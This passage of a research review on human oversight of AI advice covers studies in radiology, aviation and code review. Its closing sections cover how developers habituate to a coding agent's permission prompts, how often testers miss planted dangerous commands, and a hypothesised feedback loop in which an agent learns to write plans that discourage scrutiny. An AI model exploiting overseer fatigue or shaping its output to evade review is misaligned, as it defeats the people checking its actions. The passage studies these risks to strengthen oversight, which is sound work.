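| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

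The ranked list looks most like hypothesis-driven support, and it did worst. But GPT-4 chose and ranked the options and gave only a short justification for each. The radiologists could not ask for evidence about a diagnosis of their own. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering others. The same could happen with an evaluative AI that narrows the options before the doctor has thought of her own.

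The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being able to check it for errors, but their data only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% of the time if it was flawed, which suggests that many were not checking the reasoning closely.

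Some of the benefit came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where its answers and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. However, this comparison left out cases where AI could have made the most difference. Across all cases, the reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

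### Helping pilots before an emergency

Some decisions are hard mainly because the information is scattered. A pilot who can't reach the planned destination has to compare other airports' weather, runways and facilities, often in a hurry and using several separate tools. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "process-oriented" support for such decisions. Designers first find out which part of the decision process people struggle with, then build support for that part. They let users see and adjust what the system takes into account. Any recommendation comes late, to confirm or challenge an idea the user already has. Zhang and colleagues treat evaluative AI as a special case, suited to decisions where the hard part is weighing hypotheses.

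They tested the approach on 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot made three diversion decisions using one of four versions of a tablet app:

- The baseline version listed nearby airports once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and suggested up to three.
- The continuous version was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but never recommended an airport.
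- The combined version gave the same highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

A hand-tuned formula, and not a machine-learning model, generated the recommendations.

On the third flight, Hamburg airport closed and the app recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Other planes bound for Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too, but the app did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the app used only the information in its table.

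| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation version was significantly worse than the baseline. With eight pilots per group, the difference between the recommendation and continuous versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment shows a risk from recommendations but does not show that continuous support avoids it. The two pilots in the recommendation group who did think of traffic had both ignored the suggestions and come up with their own options.

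The highlights could also mislead. The app marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots using the baseline version saw the same runway reports without the color and dismissed them as unimportant. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they agreed the runways were safe. A designer who removes the recommendation still influences the decision by choosing what to highlight.

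On the other two flights, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport whichever version they had, but their speed differed. After an engine failure, pilots using the three versions with AI decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those using the baseline, though the 85-second gain from recommendations alone could be due to chance. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference is also uncertain. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice, while pilots with recommendations alone had to check the suggestion from scratch.

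Preparing in advance helped less after the engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the plane had flown farther by the time they chose an airport. In the Hamburg case, where nobody was in a hurry, the versions did not differ in how quickly pilots decided.

### How early should a machine propose a plan?

Thirty years earlier, another experiment with pilots varied when a computer proposed a plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights because of problems such as storms. All of them could sketch a route on a map and have the computer work out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them. For the remaining ten,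 the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case.

One of the four cases was designed so that the computer would propose a poor route, because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Layton and colleagues expected pilots who saw this proposal at the outset to be more likely to overlook what they knew about forecast uncertainty.

An earlier case shows the kind of knowledge pilots use when they plan a route themselves. One pilot, who had only the sketching tool, remarked that a storm "could move a little further south" than forecast and moved his route to allow for it. Another, who could request routes from the computer, decided to fly north of the storm before requesting one. He said the computer's route was "about what I would have in mind".

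Layton and colleagues concluded that the design strongly influenced how pilots explored their options and how well they performed. They and others call a system "brittle" when it fails in situations its designers did not anticipate. Smith, McCoy and Layton returned to this problem in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997). On average, the flight planner helped people find fuel-efficient routes, but it made some users' decisions worse when its advice was poor.

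The version that proposed a route only on request is a useful compromise, because the pilot has to decide what matters before asking but still gets a complete answer. Researchers have since also tried AI help on request with code reviewers.

### Criticizing the person's own answer

A critiquing program needs the user to propose a solution first. It takes that solution and a description of the problem, and returns comments on the solution (Irandoust, 2006, *Critiquing systems for decision support*). A conventional expert system takes only the problem and returns its own solution. Some critiquing programs also solve the problem and compare their solution with the user's. Others analyze the user's solution directly, for example by checking it against rules. A rule-checking program can warn that two drugs interact without knowing the best treatment, so it can be useful even when its knowledge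 is incomplete.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested AIDA, a critic, with medical technologists in blood banking. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff have to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donated cells. Technologists who used AIDA misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases than those who worked without decision support. This shows that criticism can be better than no help, but not that it is better than a recommendation, because neither group received one. The result also combines all four cases, so it doesn't show how AIDA affected users on a case its programmed knowledge didn't cover.

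In principle, a critic should do less harm than a recommender in such a case. If it flags nothing, the technologist still has her own answer, whereas a recommender may give her a wrong answer to start from. But she may mistake the absence of criticism for approval. A critic can also flag correct answers as wrong, and the more often it does, the less attention users are likely to give it. This matters more in a working clinic than in a test of four cases.

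Language models make critics much easier to build, but unless such a critic assesses the case first, it may just repeat the person's answer, as the AI often did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

### Effort and what users prefer

Critics object that these designs require more from people who are already busy. The evidence is mixed. Participants in the house-price experiment took about 18 minutes whichever design they used. In Benk and Miller's puzzles, the hypothesis-driven group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. Pilots with continuous support were no slower in an emergency than pilots with recommendations, but the researchers timed only the emergency and did not count the attention pilots had given the app beforehand.

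People may also want an answer. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but they were choosing between hypothetical friends and had no work to finish. Miller also cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Those designs slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least.

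Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All 32 accepted the highlights, and 30 said the app's main value was its quick overview of the information, which even the baseline version provided. Several suggested the app should show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided.

A hospital can't safely choose a design by asking users which one helps them. The radiologists in Spitzer's study rated the three formats about equally helpful, even though those who saw step-by-step reasoning were almost ten percentage points more accurate than those who saw the ranked list.

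## Experiments in code review

Oversight is easier to test in software than in medicine, because researchers can plant a fault on a known line of a program and see whether a reviewer reports it. In code review, AI also both comments on code that people wrote and writes code that people have to approve.

### Where an AI reviewer can enter

Programmers who share a body of code usually edit a copy and then open a *pull request*, a proposal to merge their edits into the shared version. The pull request has a title, a description and a *diff*, which shows the added and deleted lines. In *code review*, one or more colleagues read the diff, comment on particular lines, and either approve the change or ask for revisions.

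Code review began as formal inspection meetings with fixed roles, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Today a few reviewers usually respond when they have time, and they comment on design and maintainability as well as bugs.

An AI can review a pull request within minutes. A human reviewer can see its comments as soon as she starts reading (AI-first) or only after she has submitted her own (human-first). Authors can also run the AI on their own code before anyone else sees it, which may remove some faults but doesn't change the reviewer's task.

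### Starting from ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the AI-first order on 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues across the Java and Python versions of each of six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, which the developers then reviewed. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it. Others were bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

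Each developer received three programs to review, each under a different condition. In one condition, they worked without AI. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4 at the time. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

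| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | All issues reported (average) | Total time (average) | Confidence, out of 5 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| Perfect review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

Developers found a median of half the planted issues both with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own reviews covered 42% of the issues on average. If developers with ChatGPT had searched as thoroughly as they did without it and added its findings to their own, they would have found about 71%, assuming the two found issues independently. Either ChatGPT mostly pointed out issues the developers would have found anyway, or its comments made them search less. Tufano and colleagues believe the comments biased the search, because reviewers found hardly any planted issues that ChatGPT had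 missed.

Other figures from the experiment give this explanation some support. ChatGPT's reviews contained 8.8 issues on average, and the reviewers who were given them kept 7.1. These reviewers therefore added about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with 7.7 for reviewers who started without a ChatGPT review. But ChatGPT had already raised some issues they would have reported themselves, so the difference overstates how much less they searched.

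Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's comments also concentrated on the same parts of the code. Together, their reviews covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews, although a typical review covered about the same number of lines in both conditions. Some of this overlap was inevitable, because reviewers of the same program kept many of the same comments. But if a team assigns two reviewers to a change and both start from the same AI review, the second is less likely to notice something new.

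The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, though their ratings agreed only modestly. On average, they rated the planted issues 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues 1.6.

The paper's headline figure is that reviewers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. The 89% may be an average of each review's percentage. Neither figure measures over-reliance, because the researchers didn't establish which of ChatGPT's comments were wrong.

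The experiment was also too small to show that ChatGPT made no difference. The paper's statistical model estimates almost identical odds of finding a planted issue with and without ChatGPT, but within the margin of error, the odds with ChatGPT could be about half or twice the odds without it. A reviewer who finds 50% of issues unaided could therefore find anywhere from roughly 33% to 66% with ChatGPT.

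An earlier experiment found no narrowing of attention. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested 85 developers and students, some of whom could see existing review comments about bugs when they started. The comments reminded reviewers of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked and did not make them less likely to find other types of bug. The results may differ because a list of nearly nine issues from ChatGPT looked more like a finished review than these comments did, but no one has tested that explanation.

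### What the perfect review shows

Reviewers who received the perfect review kept essentially all of its comments, so they were willing to accept correct advice. The perfect reviews contained four issues on average, and the reviewers reported between five and six more. Unaided reviewers found about half of the four planted issues, which means they also reported between five and six others. By this rough count, a short and accurate list did not reduce the search for other problems, which suggests that the length or quality of ChatGPT's reviews may have mattered as much as the order.

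Reviewers who were given a perfect review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started from scratch. The first group didn't know the review was perfect, so they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. None of the time differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that AI reviews save time, but it doesn't prove that they slow people down.

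The radiologists in Singapore saved most of their reporting time with AI, perhaps because they could check a marked region of an X-ray at a glance. Checking a comment on code may require a reviewer to trace what the program does.

Every comment in the perfect review was correct, so accepting them all was the right response whether or not a reviewer had checked them. This condition therefore can't show whether reviewers would have caught a false comment.

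Tufano and colleagues advise teams to run the AI only after the reviewer has inspected the code and submitted comments. That way the AI's list can't influence the reviewer's search, and the AI may still add something. They acknowledge that this order won't save time. Their advice is a reasonable inference from their results, but they did not test it, because no condition in their experiment had the human review first.

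### Do the results hold for stronger AI reviewers?

GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues in programs of a few hundred lines. Today's AI reviewers are much better, and they can search an entire project and run its code. Yang and colleagues tested such reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the rest were found afterward. The human score of 50% is therefore a result of how the researchers built the test.

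The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% about five months earlier. The kinds of bugs AI finds have also changed. ChatGPT mainly added minor issues in Tufano's experiment, but in the newer test AI reviewers were better than people at catching severe bugs and worse at catching maintainability problems.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure adds the bugs that people had caught to the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that the AI found. No one reviewed these pull requests with the AI's help, so the calculation assumes that people who see the AI's comments still find everything they would have found alone and act on every correct comment. Tufano's experiment is a reason to doubt the first assumption, and the kidney trial, in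 which doctors often rejected correct advice from GPT-5, is a reason to doubt the second.

By the same figures, reviewers who accepted all the AI's correct comments but found nothing themselves would catch 71.9% of the bugs, while reviewers whose own search was unaffected would catch 82.1%. A design that orders the work to protect the reviewer's own search could therefore gain at most about ten percentage points on this test. The gain could be larger on a company's private code, where the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers sometimes trust a misleading description of a change, which could mislead a human reviewer too.

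Tufano's figure of 50% with AI help is therefore out of date. The result on time may be more likely to still hold, since even a perfect review saved no time. The best AI reviewer wrote about six comments per pull request, and someone has to check each one. The test measured whether a known bug was among the comments, not how many of the other comments were correct, so it can't show how much of that checking would be wasted.

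### AI-led review or help on request

Developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar have directly compared two ways of using an AI reviewer. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) first interviewed seven employees, who complained of large pull requests, interruptions to their work, and too little information about why a change was needed. The researchers then built an assistant on OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the change, the surrounding code and the written requirements.

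Ten employees each reviewed the same two real pull requests, one in each of two modes. In the AI-led mode, the assistant summarized the change and listed possible problems before the reviewer started. In the on-demand mode, it gave no output until the reviewer asked a question. The researchers designed the on-demand mode partly in response to Tufano's finding that reviewers focus on the lines an AI has flagged. They alternated which pull request went with which mode, watched the sessions, and interviewed each participant afterward.

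Participants generally preferred the AI-led mode, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Some said they would choose the on-demand mode for code they knew well, or when they wanted full control of the review. The article gives no counts for these preferences. Four of the ten participants belonged to the team that owned the code.

The experiment measured participants' preferences, not how many defects they found. The researchers planted no faults and did not compare the two modes on accuracy or speed. One participant guessed that a team that misses ten issues today "might miss two with a tool like this", but the study did not test this.

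It's also unclear which difference between the modes explains participants' preferences. In the AI-led mode, the assistant examined every file in the change and produced a structured review. In the on-demand mode, the researchers encouraged participants to ask specific questions rather than request an overall summary. Someone who preferred the AI-led mode may have wanted only the summary, which would fit the earlier complaints about missing information. A tool could explain the purpose of a change at the start without showing its list of suspected problems.

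Reviewers preferred AI-led review most when they knew the code least, which is also when they are least able to judge the AI's comments. In the clinical experiments, relevant expertise seemed to protect people from being misled by wrong advice. If the same is true of programmers, a team that lets reviewers choose the mode may get AI-led review where it is riskiest. But an unaided reviewer who doesn't know the code may find very little. One participant thought the tool would help most with colleagues who skim a change and approve it.

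Another participant worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. He proposed letting the AI summarize what the code does, looking for problems himself, and then asking, "Are there any further issues?" Others also suggested that the human review the code first. His proposal resembles Tufano's advice, with a summary added at the start. But the summary can also be wrong, and a reviewer who begins with a false idea of what the code does may overlook a bug.

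Randomized trials at Meta give better evidence about review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a patch (a code change) in response to a reviewer's comment. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. The delay disappeared when the team hid each patch from reviewers until they opened it. The code's author, who has to make the fix anyway, still saw the patch in full. An AI's output can therefore slow reviewers down even when it is meant for someone else, but these time measurements don't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer faults.

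None of these experiments compares AI-first with human-first review. Reviewers in WirelessCar's on-demand mode could question the AI before they had formed an opinion, so it was not human-first. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned code reviewers to the two orders. Such an experiment could show everyone the same AI review either before or after their own review, as Fogliato and colleagues did with veterinary radiologists. It would need to include some bugs that the AI misses and some AI comments that are wrong. Surveys can't settle which order works better. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which asked reviewers to compare human-written and AI-written pull requests, warns against treating the differences they reported as effects of AI authorship alone.

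### When the AI wrote the code

A person who reviews AI-written code is overseeing the AI, even if no AI helps with the review. Some companies require programmers to label this code, hoping that reviewers will take more care. Researchers have tested these labels by attaching them to code regardless of who wrote it, so that any difference in reviewers' behavior comes from the label and not the quality of the code.

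In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. GPT-4o had written one fix in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. After participants chose, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two fixes, then let them change their choices. The analysis covers 79 master's students and 14 professionals.

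Participants changed their choice in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when they heard that an AI had written it, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when they heard that a person had. Students accounted for the whole difference. The 14 professionals changed their choice in 2 of 28 cases either way, but they are too few to rule out a bias in that group.

The switches show some prejudice against AI but not better oversight. The researchers had tested and inspected all the fixes to confirm that they worked, so participants had no faulty fix to reject. Participants chose before they learned the supposed source, so the experiment could record how the label changed their minds. Most of their later explanations did not mention the source.

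The bias may fade as people get used to AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether it called the author junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. But the label was only part of a short message, and the researchers did not check whether each engineer had noticed it.

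Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it supposedly came from a junior colleague. A review tool could avoid this by hiding the author's rank until the reviewer has commented.

Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the article reports ratings and numbers of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Because the reviews were simulated, participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

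Labeling code as AI-generated can make reviewers look at it longer without changing how they look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some sections were labeled as AI-generated. Each section had the label for some participants but not for others.

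Participants spent longer looking at labeled code, especially when it was complex. On one 25-line section, they spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer. But the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading and long jumps suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough. Several participants nevertheless said they had read the labeled code more carefully.

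Jump length is only an indirect measure of thoroughness, and the study did not measure how many of its planted faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them catch more. The extra time also does not necessarily reflect distrust of AI, because the label was highlighted and included the *prompt*, the instruction that had supposedly produced the code.

Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Some read it first to understand what the code was for. Others went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the AI had done what the programmer asked. The prompt gave them something to compare the code with, unlike a warning that only says an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues recommend storing prompts with the code and letting reviewers open them on request. They also suggest that companies tell reviewers what to check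 in AI-written code, since participants with only a general sense that they should be careful each improvised an approach. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less tended to check the logic.

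## Code review and coding agents in daily use

The code review experiments took each participant a few hours at most, too short for a backlog or a habit to form. Repository records cover months of real work and show how many changes people review, how often they approve them and how much they write. Surveys cover things that logs don't, such as fatigue. But neither records nor surveys can establish cause and effect, because developers mostly choose when to use AI, and the tools, the code and the workload all change at once.

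### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By April 2026, developers were opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

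The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many changes without comment as before.

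The pattern of silent approvals suggests that reviewers are spreading a fixed amount of attention over more changes, although a reviewer may read code and approve it without commenting. There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and any slow decline in maintainability.

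In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation in 400 individual reviewers, who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects during about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate for these pull requests rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

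Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, so the drop in comments fits either explanation. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent. To separate habit from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many faulty changes each reviewer approved, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

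### What developers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed 24 others. About 9% of the people they emailed responded, and each saw only some of the questions. Four in five respondents had used AI to review code.

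| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do you use AI in review? | To understand a pull request or guide the review | 79% |
| | To generate comments and post a selection | 46% |
| | To generate comments that post automatically, unedited | 23% |
| How do you respond to AI comments? | Check whether they are valid or relevant | 89% |
| | Dismiss or flag unhelpful ones | 56% |
| | Mostly ignore them | 4% |

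Most developers said they treat an AI comment as something to check. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers offered helpful strategies for other problems with AI review, such as imprecise or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance. The answers can't be sorted into AI-first and human-first review because they don't show whether people read the AI's comments before or after looking at the code themselves.

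Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Those who used AI for review reported more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, though the association was weak. People may turn to AI because they have fallen behind. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing he "could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". Working on a busy team could also lead people both to use AI and to struggle with volume, so the association does not show that AI review adds to the backlog.

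AI may well have helped these developers, since 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Someone who was badly behind could get help from AI and still be further behind than a colleague with little to review. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a team can clear its backlog just by adopting an AI reviewer. A company could test that idea by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first.

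More than half the respondents (56%) found review more mentally draining than before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed. Nearly half (47%) said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said it was less common.

Review had also shifted toward design and intent for 71% of respondents. Some interviewees said the volume of code had forced this change on them, though it could also be a sensible division of labor, with AI handling the details. Review has other purposes that a bug count would not measure. Review felt less like mentoring to 62% of respondents, and one interviewee hesitated to let his agent review code unattended because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

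### Who does the work of checking

Two papers from October 2026 report how reviewers say they treat AI-authored pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* covers how work is divided between submitter and reviewer, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers trust and evidence. Both report on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with identical recruitment and demographic figures. They almost certainly draw on the same survey, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

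A developer can now generate a plausible change in minutes. If she submits it without an explanation or proper tests, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls this missing groundwork "reviewability debt". Reviewers try to return this work to the submitter. Before starting on an AI-authored pull request, 66.5% want automated tests to pass, 56.9% want a clear description, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Almost two thirds are more likely to postpone or skip such a pull request if its description is vague and generic.

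Respondents treated human and AI code changes differently even when the changes passed tests. If a change claimed to reorganize code without altering its behavior, 52.3% would probably accept it from a human without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept it from an AI. The true effect of authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

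Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve a change. For AI-authored code, 55.2% chose reasoning through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored code, and fewer relied on test coverage. If time ran out while part of a change was still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change and 19.4% a human-authored one. This approach is close to the human-centered framing, since the reviewer's own judgment decides and the AI's tests and description are only evidence. It is also slow, and reviewers already have too much to review.

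Reviewers may not meet these standards in practice. Yu and colleagues found that open-source reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented less. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, an AI label did not detectably change Microsoft engineers' ratings. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which such labels had no clear effect on whether people accepted a revision, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

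Of the changes to team practice covered in Newman's survey, developers most often found it helpful to expect authors to review their own code, by hand or with AI, before submitting it. This moves work to the author, who would also have to understand the code, and 49% of respondents said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify theirs.

### Human and AI comments on the same code

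*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) covers 739 comments that people left on 240 pull requests. Of these, 447 comments on 179 pull requests recommended an improvement. Many of the others were unclear or just said thanks. When ChatGPT reviewed the same files, it suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised.

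The design favors the human reviewers, because it includes only files in which a person found something to improve and treats that person's comment as the right answer. The researchers also examined 292 of ChatGPT's 1,189 additional comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful. If that share holds for the rest, ChatGPT made roughly 475 worthwhile suggestions that the reviewers had not, slightly more than the reviewers' own total, and about 700 others that someone would have to filter out. Crupi and colleagues recommend using AI as an additional check after a person has inspected the code, but they did not test this human-first order.

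The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, and it saw one file at a time. Showing it more of the pull request lowered the overlap with human comments. Models have improved greatly since then. The best AI reviewer in the test by Yang and colleagues found most of the confirmed bugs, so the 10% is an outdated measure of how well AI finds bugs. It may be less outdated for the other improvements that Crupi and colleagues counted, such as better names and tidier structure, because AI reviewers were still weaker than people on maintainability.

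### How approval becomes routine

Developers who use a coding agent also oversee it while it works. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command, gets the result and chooses the next action. With manual permissions, the program pauses before any action its rules don't already allow, shows the action to the developer and waits for her to approve or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default in March 2026 was to ask before every file edit and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system).

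Permission prompts clearly fit the machine-centered framing, because the agent's next step determines when the developer has to decide and what she decides about. She is responsible for whether the finished change does what her team needs without damaging anything, but at each prompt she decides only whether one command may run. To decide well, she has to remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. For example, deleting a folder may be harmless if the agent just created it, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of someone's data.

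Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe the work as a whole, though they may also give people more to disagree with. Nearly half of users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

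Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

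The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Part of the decline over a session may come from differences between testers, if those who clicked through prompts fastest also saw the most prompts. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Still, even fresh testers had a refusal rate of only 17%, so fatigue cannot be the whole problem.

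### Designing for the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current design centers the agent and that effective oversight requires centering the person. An agent can take costly or irreversible actions that nobody anticipated in testing, so someone has to watch it as it runs. That person is usually also the user, who is trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them, so she starts approving them without looking. Over time, she also loses the skills she would need to spot a mistake, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms.

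Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, specific to AI that learns from its users. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write plans that discourage scrutiny. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened.

Their proposals for the interface include:

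- having the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation
- letting her decide whether and when to see the AI's output
- asking at high-stakes moments what evidence would change her mind
- setting limits within which the agent can act without approval
- grouping related actions so that she reviews a completed piece of work instead of single commands.

They also want employers to change how they staff oversight. Overseers would take breaks, rotate between tasks, share long shifts and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers would choose people with relevant expertise who don't personally benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give an overseer who misses them a break or more training.

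Planting errors is the most useful of these proposals for research, because it would supply the measure that Yu and colleagues lacked. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the results against staff. Frequent rotation would make it harder for developers to review a smaller part of the codebase, which those in Newman's survey rated among the most helpful ways to manage their attention. The proposals draw on research into automation and human-computer interaction, but the paper does not test them on people overseeing agents.

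Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that agents take actions the user has to authorize along the way, instead of returning results for her to judge as a search engine does, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

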